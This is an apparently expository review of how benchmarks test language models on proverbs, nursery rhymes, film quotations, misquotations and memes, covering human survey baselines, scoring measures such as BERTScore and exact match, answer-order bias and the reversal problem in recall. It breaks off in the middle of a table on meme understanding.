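All of Permyakov's respondents lived in or near Moscow, but not all had grown up there. In the first questionnaire, native Muscovites did not know an average of 174 of the 1,491 sayings, compared with 160 for those who had grown up elsewhere. People raised in the eastern part of central Russia missed the fewest, 125, while people from the Caucasus, the upper Volga and the east missed about 200. These differences are modest for sayings chosen as widely known, and even the weakest of these groups knew about 87% of them.

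The Syrian dialect proverbs in WISDOM come from a printed collection of folk expressions from Suwayda, a region in southern Syria. A native speaker from Aleppo might not know many of them, so a model's score on them is weak evidence of how well it knows Syrian proverbs in general.

A national human baseline would be almost useless for the regional words in MERA's RussianRegions. Suppose 90% of people know a word in a region with 3% of the population, and nobody knows it elsewhere. In a national sample, 2.7% would know it. If the others guessed, accuracy on a four-option question would be 0.027 + 0.973 × 0.25, or 27%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. A useful baseline would need respondents from each word's region.

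Age made more difference than sex or education in Permyakov's second questionnaire. Women aged 40 or over with higher education failed to complete 51 of the 540 sayings on average, compared with 106 for men under 40 without higher education. We can't tell from one survey whether people learn proverbs as they get older or whether each generation knows fewer. Krikmann found little difference between the middle-aged and those over 60, but the older group consisted of only 11 women. He had expected riddles to be a strength of older people and could not explain why younger people did relatively well on them.

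The sayings people know also change over time. Political slogans were among the best-known items in Moscow in the 1970s, so a benchmark based on Permyakov's list would include a good deal of Soviet material. It would also lack "we wanted the best, but it turned out as always", which Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin said in 1993, ten years after Permyakov's death. In the new survey, 329 of the 340 people could complete that saying. Memes probably change much faster, so evaluators should date their surveys and repeat them.

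Recruiting respondents online makes surveys cheaper, but it affects who answers. More than four in five of Kotova's respondents were women. Dozens were students of about 20 from the city of Oryol, mostly studying languages, and one was a folklorist who mentioned having read Permyakov. If the differences found in Moscow still hold, the high share of educated women would raise the scores and the large number of students would lower them. These effects may partly cancel out, but the percentages are still not reliable estimates for all Russians.

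People who fill in an online form can also look up the endings, or get tired. Krikmann thought fatigue might have worsened the results for the jokes and joking replies at the end of Permyakov's questionnaire, which had fewer items than Kotova's. RuBIN used crowdworkers, and people paid by the task have a reason to hurry. Shorter questionnaires, with items in random order, would help with both fatigue and hurrying.

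### What collections leave out

Most benchmarks start from written sources. Grzybek notes that compilers of proverb collections have usually just copied from earlier ones. If an evaluator finds a proverb in three books, all three may have taken it from the same source. A wording can also stay in print long after people have stopped using it, or even if they never used it. One Slovenian collection, for example, has a version of "after the hail it's too late to ring the bell" that Grzybek considers out of use.

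Large archives have a different bias. Krikmann compares the Russian results with Estonian proverbs that folklorists had collected parish by parish. Roughly 8,200 of them were recorded in only one parish each, about 1,500 in two, and only eight in more than 80. A random sample from such an archive would be mostly local sayings that few Estonians had ever heard. Native speakers who review a large collection may reject some of these, but a careful reviewer may keep an unfamiliar proverb because it sounds genuine and has a respectable source.

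Choosing the proverbs that occur most often in ordinary text would avoid this problem, but it could miss proverbs that people know well and rarely write. Olga Frolova, in *О паремиологическом минимуме*, looked up 139 proverbs from Permyakov's minimum in Russian texts from 2000 to 2020, about 84 million words in 41,563 documents. Only one proverb appeared in more than 100 documents. Five appeared in 40 to 45, another five in about 30, and the other 128 in fewer. Some of the proverbs may also have gone out of fashion since the 1970s.

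A proverb that occurs only 35 times in 84 million words may still be familiar to a language model, since it would occur about 4,000 times in ten billion words of similar text. Models and evaluators are most likely to miss proverbs that people say at home or in a local dialect and almost never write. Chafik and colleagues included oral tradition where they could, but most of the sources they describe are books and websites. A benchmark drawn from such sources will tend to leave out the sayings that a model has had the least chance to learn, so its scores may overstate the model's familiarity with the spoken culture.

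## How well do models explain and match proverbs?

A model can finish a proverb without any idea what it means. The three tasks in WISDOM need more than the wording. In the first, a model gets a proverb with the name of its language or dialect and explains in one English sentence what it means and how people use it. In the second, it chooses the best of 20 categories, such as "Luck & Chance" or "Appearance vs. Reality". In the third, it names an established proverb in another language that makes the same point. Chafik and colleagues tested seven models and published these results in November 2026:

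| Model | Explanation, human rating (0–1) | Explanation, BERTScore (0–1) | Category, F1 (0–1) | Equivalent proverb, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.869 | 0.35 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.871 | 0.33 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.64 | 0.867 | 0.32 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.862 | 0.29 | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.859 | 0.23 | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.834 | 0.13 | 0.2% |
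| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.24 | 0.844 | 0.11 | 0.0% |

BERTScore automatically scores the same explanations that people rated. F1 summarises how well a model assigned proverbs to categories. For each category, precision *P* is the share of the proverbs the model put there that belong there, and recall *R* is the share of the proverbs belonging there that the model put there. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), averaged here over the categories, with larger categories given more weight.

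Human raters judged that the best model explains proverbs rather well, while exact-match scoring suggests that no model can find an equivalent at all. The tasks differ in difficulty, but much of this contrast comes from how the answers were marked.

### What the human ratings mean

Native speakers rated the explanations of 310 proverbs, ten from each language or dialect, from 1 to 5. A 5 is flawless and a 4 has a minor fault. A 3 has the basic meaning right but lacks cultural depth, repeats the proverb or contains filler. A 2 is too general, too literal or wrong about the context, and a 1 is unusable. Chafik and colleagues then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Some of their averages are below 0.2, the lowest value that dividing by 5 could give, so they must have converted each rating *r* to (*r* − 1)/4. Gemini 3 Flash's 0.79 is therefore an average rating of 4.1, and Qwen3's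 0.31 is 2.3.

These ratings measure how well a model follows instructions as well as how well it understands proverbs. A model that always got the basic meaning right but always began with "This proverb means" could get a 3 every time, or 0.5. The small models misunderstood many proverbs, but they also lost points for ignoring instructions, for instance by copying the proverb in its original language.

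The three models at the bottom have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the others are probably far larger. As the WISDOM paper points out, the gap is therefore mostly due to size, not to whether a company publishes its model. The test also included none of the strongest models of late 2026, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the lighter, cheaper versions in their model families. The best current systems would probably score above 0.79.

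Models did worse on Arabic dialects than on standard Arabic. The seven models averaged 0.62 on Classical Arabic and 0.63 on Modern Standard Arabic, the written language of newspapers and schools, but about 0.42 on the 17 collections of dialect proverbs. Dialect scores ranged from 0.65 for Egyptian to 0.22 for Mauritanian. Most European languages scored between 0.58 and 0.77, but Luxembourgish scored 0.43. Each dialect had ten proverbs and different reviewers, so small differences between dialects mean little. Obscure proverbs may also partly explain the lower dialect scores.

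The result for Hindi, 0.17, is suspiciously low. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, yet the models scored far lower on it than on Luxembourgish, and not much higher than on Kashmiri, at 0.10. In the category task, they got an average of 6% of the Hindi proverbs right, compared with 47% for German. Choosing at random from the 20 categories would give 5%. If some explanations and categories in the Hindi data were matched to the wrong proverbs, the scores would be similarly low, because the reviewers also saw the reference explanation. This is only a guess, but someone should check the data before concluding that models can't explain Hindi proverbs.

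### Why automatic scores miss the difference

Rating explanations by hand takes time and requires native speakers, so evaluators often have a program compare each explanation with a reference written by a person. One such program, BERTScore, uses a small language model to turn every token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It finds the closest match in the explanation for each token of the reference and averages the similarities. It then does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages with the F1 formula.

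For example, the invented explanations "The proverb warns people not to trust strangers" and "The proverb warns people not to trust relatives" describe different lessons but share every word except the last, so nearly every token has a close match. An explanation of the first lesson in completely different words could easily get a lower score.

In WISDOM, people rated Gemini 3 Flash's explanations 0.47 higher than Qwen3's on a scale of 0 to 1, but its BERTScore, an automatic measure, was only 0.01 higher. BERTScore ranked the four larger models above the three small ones. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 differed by only 0.003 in BERTScore, while people rated their explanations 0.55 and 0.31. The other automatic measures did not rank the best model first either. GPT-5.4 came first on BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came first on a measure that compares whole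 sentences.

Automatic scores can also reverse human experts' ranking of models. In *Jawaher*, Magdy, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had seven models explain proverbs from Arabic dialects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's English explanations had the lowest BERTScore, below even those of three small open models, but two human experts rated them highest for depth and cultural relevance. The extra detail may have lowered the score, since BERTScore measures similarity to a reference explanation, which may lack that background. GPT-4o came first on BERTScore and last on BLEURT, another automatic measure, while the experts found its explanations the clearest and most correct.

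Magdy and colleagues tried GPT-4o as a third rater alongside two experts. They measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On the cultural relevance of the Arabic explanations, the two experts had an alpha of 0.70. Adding GPT-4o lowered it to 0.05, and the team left out GPT-4o's ratings. The experts agreed much less with each other on the clarity of the English explanations, with an alpha of 0.16.

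Research on translation has found similar faults. *Proverbs Run in Pairs* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a proverb whose expected translation was "Spare the rod and spoil the child". The translation "Discipline brings forth filial children" has much the same meaning but scored 0 out of 100 on BLEU. COMET, a program trained on human ratings of translations, gave it 60, compared with 95 for the expected wording.

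Newer judges are better, but not always. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) tested 21 automatic systems on pairs of translations, one literal and one idiomatic. For "when pigs fly", the idiomatic French version is "when hens have teeth". Most systems preferred the literal translations. Only three consistently preferred the idiomatic ones, and Gemma-4-31B was the only LLM judge among them.

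Results also depend on the choice of measure. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025), COMET scores for Gemini 3's translations correlated with human ratings at 0.85, while BLEU scores correlated at only 0.17. Before using an automatic measure for proverbs, evaluators should compare it with human ratings on the same kind of material.

### One category for each proverb

"Familiarity breeds contempt" could go under "Human Nature, Emotions & Psychological States" or "Friendship, Conflict & Social Relations". In WISDOM each proverb has one category, so one of these answers would count as wrong.

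The second annotators agreed with the first on 56% of categories, which gives some idea of what a good score would be. If a native expert would get about 56%, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy of 35% is still low, but much closer to expert level than a comparison with 100% suggests. In some languages the gap is small. On Italian proverbs, the seven models averaged 45%, even with the weak models included, and the two annotators agreed on 50%. For Tunisian Arabic, the models averaged only 36%, while the annotators agreed on 75%. The samples differed, but the comparison suggests that the Italian score is low mainly because the categories overlap, whereas the Tunisian score reflects a real weakness in the models.

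### One accepted equivalent

In the third task, a model has to produce the proverb in the answer key word for word, apart from minor clean-up by the scoring program. Judging from the published percentages, there were about 590 questions, so GPT-5.4's top score of 1.4% is eight matches. Gemini 3 Flash had seven.

One question asks for a French equivalent of the Mandarin proverb *wú gōng bù shòu lù*, which means that someone who has contributed nothing should not accept a reward. The answer key has *On n'a rien pour rien* ("you get nothing for nothing"). Gemini 3 Flash answered *On n'a rien sans rien*, which differs by one word and also means that you have to give something to get something. Chafik and colleagues themselves present this answer as a success, but it scores zero under exact match. ProverbIT's looser comparison would have accepted it. Each sentence has 21 characters, counting spaces,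 and 17 of them match, so the similarity is 34/42, or 0.81, just above the threshold of 0.8.

GPT-5.4 answered *Tout salaire mérite travail* ("every wage deserves work"), which is not a French proverb but looks like a scrambled version of *Tout travail mérite salaire* ("all work deserves pay"). The answer also scores zero, so exact match gives the same score to a good answer and an invented one.

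Old spelling can make a match nearly impossible. One Portuguese answer is *Cada hum se contente com o que Deos lhe dá* ("let everyone be content with what God gives them"). People now write *um* and *Deus*, so a model that had learned this proverb would probably still fail to match it.

Some of the pairs are also questionable as equivalents. Annotators linked each proverb to an English one, and proverbs in two other languages form a pair if they are linked to the same English proverb. Second annotators agreed with 59% of the English links for Mandarin and 97% for French. If the disagreements are independent, they would agree with both links in about 57% of Mandarin–French pairs (0.59 × 0.97). Even the example above is a loose match, because the Mandarin proverb is about declining a reward and the French one is about having to earn or pay for things.

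The exact match scores are therefore almost useless for measuring whether models can find equivalent proverbs. Native speakers could rate the proposed proverbs, as they did the explanations, and mark separately whether each one is a real proverb and whether it fits.

### Persian proverbs in conversation and in English

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of unlisted right answers, as long as only one option is right. *MasalBench* (Kalhor and Bahrak, 2026) used such questions to test eight models on Persian proverbs in two ways.

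The first test puts 1,000 well-known proverbs into short dialogues. One person says something, the other replies with a proverb, and the model picks what the second person meant from four answers. One of the three wrong answers takes the proverb literally, one is plausible, and one is irrelevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the dialogues and wrong answers, and the two researchers, both native speakers, checked them.

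The second test has 700 questions, each with a Persian proverb and two English ones. One English proverb is the equivalent, and the other resembles the Persian proverb in wording, tone or imagery but means something else. Gemini again proposed the pairs and the researchers checked them.

The models answered 90.3% to 94.3% of the dialogue questions correctly, but only 64.7% to 79.3% of those on English equivalents. Guessing would score 25% on the first test and 50% on the second. Correcting for this widens the gap, with ranges of 87% to 92% on the first test and 29% to 59% on the second.

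That correction slightly overstates scores on the dialogue test. The models chose the literal and irrelevant options at most 2% of the time each, so many questions were in effect a choice between two options. Treating every question as a two-way choice lowers the dialogue range to 81–89%, still far above the range for English equivalents.

The dialogues may help the models a lot, though. One proverb translates literally as "soup not eaten and mouth burnt", and Iranians use it when someone is blamed for something they didn't benefit from. If a man complains that his boss punished him for a colleague's mistake and his friend replies with this proverb, a model can infer the friend's meaning from the complaint alone. An evaluator could test this by replacing the proverbs with blanks and seeing how many questions the models still answer correctly.

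To find the English equivalent, a model must know proverbs in both languages and compare their lessons without a story to help. Its score also depends on whether the paired proverbs are in fact equivalent. Kalhor and Bahrak note that true equivalents are rare, so bilingual Iranians might well dispute some of the answers. Giving them the same test would show how much of the gap is due to the models.

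Large open models did well on both tests. DeepSeek V3.1 was best on the dialogues and DeepSeek R1 on the equivalents, ahead of GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. This supports the view that the weak open models in WISDOM did poorly because they were small.

### How much the wrong options matter

Commercial models also did very well at matching Brazilian proverbs to stories. For *BRoverbs*, Almeida, Bonás and Santos (2025) had GPT-4 write three short stories for each of 193 proverbs. A model must pick either the right proverb for a story or the right story for a proverb from five options. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 97%, while Llama 3 8B got 75% when choosing a proverb but only 48% when choosing a story.

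The distractors were random proverbs or stories, most of them unrelated to the right answer. Some fitted too well, because several Brazilian proverbs have similar lessons, and the researchers had to replace them. After a first check by hand, they rechecked the 12% of questions that at least one of four commercial models had answered wrongly, and about a third of these needed changes. The second check will have raised these models' scores somewhat, because it covered only questions that at least one of them had missed.

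Distractors with a similar theme make the task much harder. *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) groups proverbs by theme. It takes one distractor from the same group as the right answer and another, with similar wording or meaning, from a different group. In one Japanese question, a teacher checks exam papers twice before handing them out. The right proverb is "Tap the stone bridge before crossing", but seven models got it wrong, and four of those chose a proverb about the value of experience. Of 14 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, the best scored 93.0% on Japanese and 70.1% on Arabic. Qwen3 32B got 67.4% on Arabic, whereas QwQ 32B, a model of the same size from the same company, got 90.3% on the Persian dialogues. The languages and models differ, but the distractors probably explain some of the gap.

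### Ethiopian proverbs since 2024

Two years before WISDOM, *ProverbEval* (Azime, Tonja and colleagues, 2024) showed how much such scores can depend on the set-up. It tested models on proverbs in English and four Ethiopian languages: Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Tigrinya and Ge'ez, an ancient language that survives mainly as a second language. In the main task, a model chose a proverb's meaning from four options.

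The order of the options strongly affected small models. Across all languages and settings, Llama 3 8B averaged 31% with the options in random order, 73% when the right answer always came first and 9% when it always came last, because it mostly chose the first option. GPT-4o was much steadier, averaging 70%, 68% and 61% in the same three conditions. Random order prevents this bias from inflating a score, but a model that always picks the first option will then get about 25%, however much it knows about proverbs.

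Models usually did better with instructions in English than in the language of the proverb. On the Ethiopian languages, Llama 3 70B scored 41% with English instructions and 27% with native-language ones. On Amharic proverbs, however, five of the seven models, including GPT-4o, did somewhat better with Amharic instructions. GPT-4o scored 0.08% on Ge'ez with native-language instructions. Guessing would have given about 25%, so the program that extracted the answers probably failed to find them in the model's replies. Azime and colleagues warn that results for closed models depend heavily on how answers are extracted.

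In 2026, Haj Ahmed and Grissom reused ProverbEval's Amharic proverbs but asked models which proverb fits a new situation. The best of their 14 models, Gemma 3 27B, scored 41.3%, or about 22% after correction for guessing, and most of the others were close to chance. In Amharic, even Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B strongly favoured certain answer positions, whereas in the other languages all but the smallest models spread their answers fairly evenly over the four positions. We would expect a model that can hardly read the question to choose by position, so the Amharic scores are weak evidence of how well these models understand proverbs.

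Some of the questions may also be hard to read. A language model wrote the Amharic situations, and one native speaker checked a sample of 100. For 38% of the test questions, three LLM judges gave low marks, disagreed or failed to produce a usable verdict. Leaving those questions out changed the leading models' scores by no more than 1.3 points, but judges that struggle with Amharic may have missed many bad questions. The study included no commercial models, and WISDOM has no Ethiopian languages, so neither shows how well the strongest models of 2026 understand Amharic proverbs.

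## What does reciting rhymes, songs and film lines show?

Proverbs can test understanding as well as recall, but nursery rhymes mostly test recall because many have no meaning to understand. There is also much less evidence on rhymes, songs and film lines than on proverbs. RuBIN includes songs and film lines among many other kinds of phrase, and most of the other evidence comes from studies that used rhymes, poems or films to investigate something else.

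### How a model stores a rhyme

At each point in a training text, a model gives every possible next word (strictly, token) a probability. Training makes the word that came next slightly more probable. Most sentences could continue in many ways, so no single word becomes very likely. But "Humpty Dumpty sat on a" nearly always continues with "wall", and after enough repetitions the model gives "wall" almost all the probability. The model can recite the rhyme by predicting each word from the ones before it, so it doesn't need to store the rhyme as a unit.

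The probability of reciting a whole text of *n* words, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

*P*(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) = *P*(*w*₁) × *P*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × *P*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

Small errors add up when a model recites a whole verse. If it draws each word at random according to its probabilities, and the right word always has a 99% chance, it will recite 30 words perfectly 74% of the time. At 90% per word, it will succeed only 4% of the time, though it would still do very well on items that ask for a single word. Chatbots do better than this because they usually favour the most likely words, but reciting a full verse is still a harder test than supplying the last word.

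A model can get the last word of a rhyme or saying right without having memorized it. Someone who has never heard of Jack and Jill could guess that "to fetch a pail of" ends in "water". In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) looked for expressions that rule out such guesses. Each had to have only one correct ending, and the whole beginning had to be necessary to find it. After "crying over spilt", a model going by meaning alone could choose "wine" or "juice", so "milk" is good evidence of recall. They removed many expressions, including "boys will be boys", because the beginning gives the ending away, which left 814 English idioms. The line about the pail of water would probably have been removed too.

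Haviv and colleagues then studied how the prediction develops across the model's layers, which process the text one after another. They worked out which next word would rank first after each layer. GPT-2 large, a model from 2019, completed 392 of the 814 idioms. In these cases, the word it finally predicted started at around 3,000th place on average. It reached first place by about layer 20 with a probability still below 0.1, which then rose sharply to more than 0.6. When the model got an idiom wrong or continued an ordinary sentence from Wikipedia, the final probability was only about 0.2, and the rise in rank and the rise in probability were much less distinct stages.

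To check this, the team switched off parts of the smaller GPT-2 medium while it completed 100 idioms it had memorised. Switching off parts of the early layers often changed the word it produced, but doing the same to the upper layers rarely did. This suggests that the model retrieves the word in its early layers and raises the word's probability in later ones. The much larger models of 2026 may not work the same way. If they do, evaluators with access to a model's internals could check whether an answer came from memory. In the 2022 study, simple classifiers distinguished memorised idioms from other predictions with 77% to 85% accuracy.

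### Why the line before is harder

Most people who know "Humpty Dumpty" can say what comes after "Humpty Dumpty had a great fall", but many would start again from the top to say what comes before "All the king's horses and all the king's men". Language models have a similar problem. In a test of just 20 poems in *Anchor function* (2024), GPT-4 was right 95% of the time (probably 19 poems) when asked for the next line, but only 5% of the time (probably one poem) when asked for the previous one.

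Pretraining gives a model a lot of practice at predicting the second line from the first and none at predicting the first from the second. In principle, the model could still find the earlier line using Bayes' rule. Given a line *r*, it would look for the line *s* that maximises

*P*(*r* | *s*) × *P*(*s*)

The model can calculate both probabilities for any candidate *s*, but it cannot practically try them all, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible lines of ten tokens.

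The difficulty comes from the direction of training. *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models trained from scratch learned reversed and normal text equally well. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) added reversed text to the training data, which reduced the problem and in some cases eliminated it.

The same thing happens with facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" and then asked for the director's name. Models with ordinary next-word training got almost none of these reversed questions right. Training a model to fill in blanks helped, but only if the name was sometimes the blank. Even the successful models seemed to store the fact and its reverse as two separate entries.

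A model that can't give the previous line may therefore still have memorized the text. It may also understand the question, since *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes such failures in controlled experiments to word order rather than an inability to understand reversed relations.

The choice of direction can even change which model looks best. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, a model that starts with a blank answer and can fill in its words in any order. The test used 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems:

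| Model | Next line | Previous line | Previous as a share of next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 82.7% | 34.3% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% | 50% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% | 87% |

LLaDA was the best at giving the previous line of a poem but by far the worst at continuing one, perhaps because it had trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, compared with 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. A test that asked only for previous lines would misleadingly suggest that LLaDA knew the poems best.

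### A way round through the title

*RECALL* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2025) looked at how a model might find an earlier line without changes to its training. Its main example is the American national anthem. GPT-4 could give the line after "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", but it kept giving wrong answers when asked for the line before. Llama 3 405B, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same trouble, even when told to reason step by step or eliminate wrong answers.

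The proposed solution relies on repeated phrases, especially titles. A web page about a rhyme often repeats the title after the text, and rhymes often begin with their title. A model that continues from a late line can therefore reach the title and then go on to the opening lines. Nwadike and colleagues call the repeated words "cycle tokens". "Star-Spangled Banner", for example, occurs 73 times in the Wikipedia article on the anthem.

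They tested the idea on a very small model with sequences of numbers. One training sequence was 79, 155, 264, 79, where 79 stands for the title. The model had to get from 264 back to 155, which it did by predicting 79 after 264 and then 155 after 79. It went forwards around a loop and never learned to go backwards. In this set-up it reached 100% accuracy, and the loop still worked with up to 64 intervening numbers, provided the model's internal representations were large enough.

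Real titles are less reliable because many words can follow them. When the repeated number had *n* equally common continuations, the model picked the right one about 1/*n* of the time. The loop failed completely when another training sequence had the same two numbers in the same order but continued differently. This could easily happen with a rhyme, since "Humpty Dumpty" on a web page may be followed by "sat on a wall" or by "is a character in an English nursery rhyme".

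For real texts, Nwadike and colleagues first asked the model for the lines around the given one, then asked it to find the preceding line in its own answer. They report that this two-prompt method worked every time for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

However, the texts were easy ones, because ChatGPT suggested them and the team checked that Llama 3 405B knew them. The paper reports 50 texts, but its appendix lists 42, about 30 of which are nursery rhymes. The paper doesn't give the number of lines tested or an overall score for the direct question, so we can't tell how much the second prompt added.

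The success of the two prompts also doesn't show that repeated titles cause the recall. A model that recognises a line from the anthem could recite the anthem from the beginning. A better test would compare equally well-known texts that differ in how often they repeat their titles. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge that linking recall to particular repeated phrases would require further study of the models' internals.

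Still, if a model fails to give the previous line of a rhyme, evaluators should ask it to write out the whole verse before concluding that it doesn't know the rhyme. Newer models that reason at length before answering may write out the verse without being asked, and would probably answer such questions much better than GPT-4 did.

### What makes a film line memorable

Film lines differ from rhymes because people remember only a few sentences from a script. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues (2012), in *You had me at hello*, asked whether a line's wording affects whether people remember it. They took about 2,200 lines that users of the film website IMDb had listed as memorable and paired each with another line of the same length, spoken by the same character at nearly the same point in the film.

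The memorable line had the less common wording in about 60% of the pairs, while its grammar was at least as ordinary. Memorable lines were also easier to use outside the film, because they had fewer past-tense verbs and fewer words such as "he" and "they", which depend on something said earlier.

These differences could inflate scores on a multiple-choice test. When shown pairs of lines from films they had not seen, six people picked the memorable line 78% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The correction for guessing would wrongly credit them with knowing 56% of the lines. A test of film quotes should therefore use wrong options that also sound like famous lines.

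It is also hard to find out how often a line appeared in a model's training data. The researchers tried counting search results, but many famous lines are also ordinary sentences that people use without thinking of a film. Adding the film's title to the search removes most of those, but also many real quotations, because people who quote a famous line rarely name the film. For the same reason, a model might complete a line correctly but fail to identify the film, so a benchmark should score the wording and the source separately.

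### What models know about films they haven't watched

The best recent evidence on films concerns stories and images rather than quotations. For *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) wrote 779 four-option questions about 61 popular films, the latest from 1963. The questions were meant for models that can process a film's video or audio. To test how many questions models could answer without either, the team gave three models only the title, the year and the question. Gemini Pro 3.1 scored 39.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 40.7% and GPT 5.5 38.8%.

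After correction for guessing, these scores are between 18% and 21%. The models also seem to have answered many of the same questions correctly. Bamman and colleagues removed 151 questions to bring the average score down to about 25%, starting with those that the largest number of models had answered correctly. The published percentages imply that all three models were right on nearly all of these 151. With independent guessing, all three would have been right on only about 12 of the original 779 questions.

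What they could answer depended on the type of question:

| Type of question | Original number | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of gender and social groups | 36 | 38.9% |
| Symbolism | 29 | 24.1% |
| Order of events | 68 | 22.1% |
| Plot | 196 | 20.9% |
| Objects | 115 | 20.0% |
| Character | 162 | 16.7% |
| Perspective | 58 | 15.5% |
| Setting | 115 | 13.0% |

The likely reason is that people write about some aspects of films much more than others. One representation question is whether a film passes the Bechdel test, which requires two named women to talk to each other about something other than a man. Critics and fans discuss this online. One setting question is which of several buildings we never see from the inside, and hardly anyone would write that down. The 38.9% is a rough figure because it comes from only 36 representation questions, but the gap between it and the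 figure for setting is too large to be due to chance alone.

Models may have answered some questions correctly without remembering the particular film. They could infer what a 1940s Hollywood heroine would probably do, or notice that one option was worded differently. Bamman and colleagues could have separated these explanations by also asking the questions without the title and year.

The team found a slight to moderate negative correlation between a film's number of search results and how well the best systems did on it. These systems watched the film or read descriptions of it. But the analysis used only the 628 questions left after the team had removed those that models could most easily answer from what they had read, so it provides little evidence about whether online discussion helps a model remember a film.

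### Famous misquotations

In most tests of recall, the commonest wording is also the right answer. Misquotations are useful because they can separate the two. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, included them among 817 questions designed to elicit false beliefs that models pick up from human writing. The questions, which are available on Hugging Face's *truthful qa* page, include three famous film lines:

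| Film | Accepted answer | Popular wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* | "Magic mirror on the wall…" | "Mirror, mirror, on the wall…" |
| *The Empire Strikes Back* | "No. I am your father" | "Luke, I am your father" |
| *The Wizard of Oz* | "Toto, I've a feeling we're not in Kansas…" | "Toto, I don't think we're in Kansas…" |

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of web pages quoting Darth Vader use the wrong version. A model trained to predict typical text will then tend to produce that version, and more text of the same kind won't help. To answer correctly, the model has to give more weight to a script or a reliable correction than to the majority of pages. A proper test would include an actual count, but the wrong version is certainly widespread. The fact-checking website Snopes points out that a character says it in the 1995 comedy *Tommy Boy*, and pages that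 correct the mistake also have to repeat it.

TruthfulQA's overall results fit this explanation. Larger models in the same family were generally less truthful, and the largest GPT-Neo/J model scored 17 points below one about 60 times smaller. Some newer models tested later improved with size. Small changes to the questions also helped show where the errors came from. GPT-3 answered that broomsticks can be used for flying, but when the question asked about mops instead, it answered that they can be used to clean floors. These results cover many subjects, so they don't measure how often the models got film lines wrong.

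The original questions would be a poor test today. The questions and answers have been public for five years, so models have probably trained on them. "Luke, I am your father" is also now well known as a misquotation, and asking for someone's "exact words" strongly hints that the popular version is wrong. A better test would mix less famous misquotations with lines that people usually quote correctly.

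Evaluators also have to check what was actually said. TruthfulQA accepts "one small step for a man" as Neil Armstrong's words on the moon and counts the version without "a" as false. Armstrong said he meant "a man", but many listeners can't hear the "a" in the recording. A model shouldn't lose a point for giving the version most people hear.

### When a model won't recite

A model can also fail to give a line because developers try to stop chatbots from reproducing copyrighted text at length. Nwadike and colleagues note that companies deliberately make training data hard to extract. A chatbot might refuse to recite a song, summarise it instead, or stop after a few words. An exact-match score would count all of these responses as if the model didn't know the words.

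If refusals count as failures, a model that knows 90% of the songs in a test but refuses to recite 40% of those it knows would score 54% (0.9 × 0.6), lower than a model that knows only 60% and never refuses. TruthfulQA instead counts "No comment" as a truthful answer, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how informative the answers were.

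Refusals should affect recent songs and film scripts more than traditional nursery rhymes, which are old enough to be free of copyright, as the newer material usually isn't. If a chatbot does better on rhymes than on pop songs, this may reflect its developer's policy as much as what it has learned. A chatbot is also less likely to refuse a request for one missing word than a request for a whole verse. Neither the RECALL study nor the Hollywood study reports how often models refused, so the size of the effect is unclear.

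Copyright also affects which works end up in tests. Bamman and colleagues used old copyright records to choose films that were probably in the public domain, so that rights holders would be less likely to have the material taken down. The resulting benchmark contains nothing from the past 60 years, the period most of today's famous film lines come from.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by counting refusals separately and by using multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer with a letter instead of reproducing lyrics. If the model's weights are available, they can also compare the probabilities it assigns to the real line and to several plausible alternatives, much as Mosolova and Seddah did with their quiz questions. A model that refuses to recite a lyric may still assign the real line a far higher probability than the alternatives.

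## Can models explain memes?

Most of what a reader needs to understand a meme lies outside its words. The picture is often a template, an image that people reuse with new captions, and the joke depends on how they normally use it. Several benchmarks therefore test whether models can explain memes, and some also record the errors in the explanations.

### What it takes to understand one meme

*MemeBench* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) analyses a meme about Thanos, the villain in the *Avengers* films who kills half of all living things by snapping his fingers. The caption is "Avengers: 'Thanos just wiped out half of all life.' Plants:", and below it a monkey puppet glances sideways and then looks away. Plants are alive too, so half of them should have died, but the films mostly show people and animals disappearing. The puppet represents the plants, which are keeping quiet and hoping nobody asks.

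A model could go wrong at several points. The failures in this table are invented:

| Step | What the reader needs | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | A puppet looks sideways, then away | Describing the puppet as angry |
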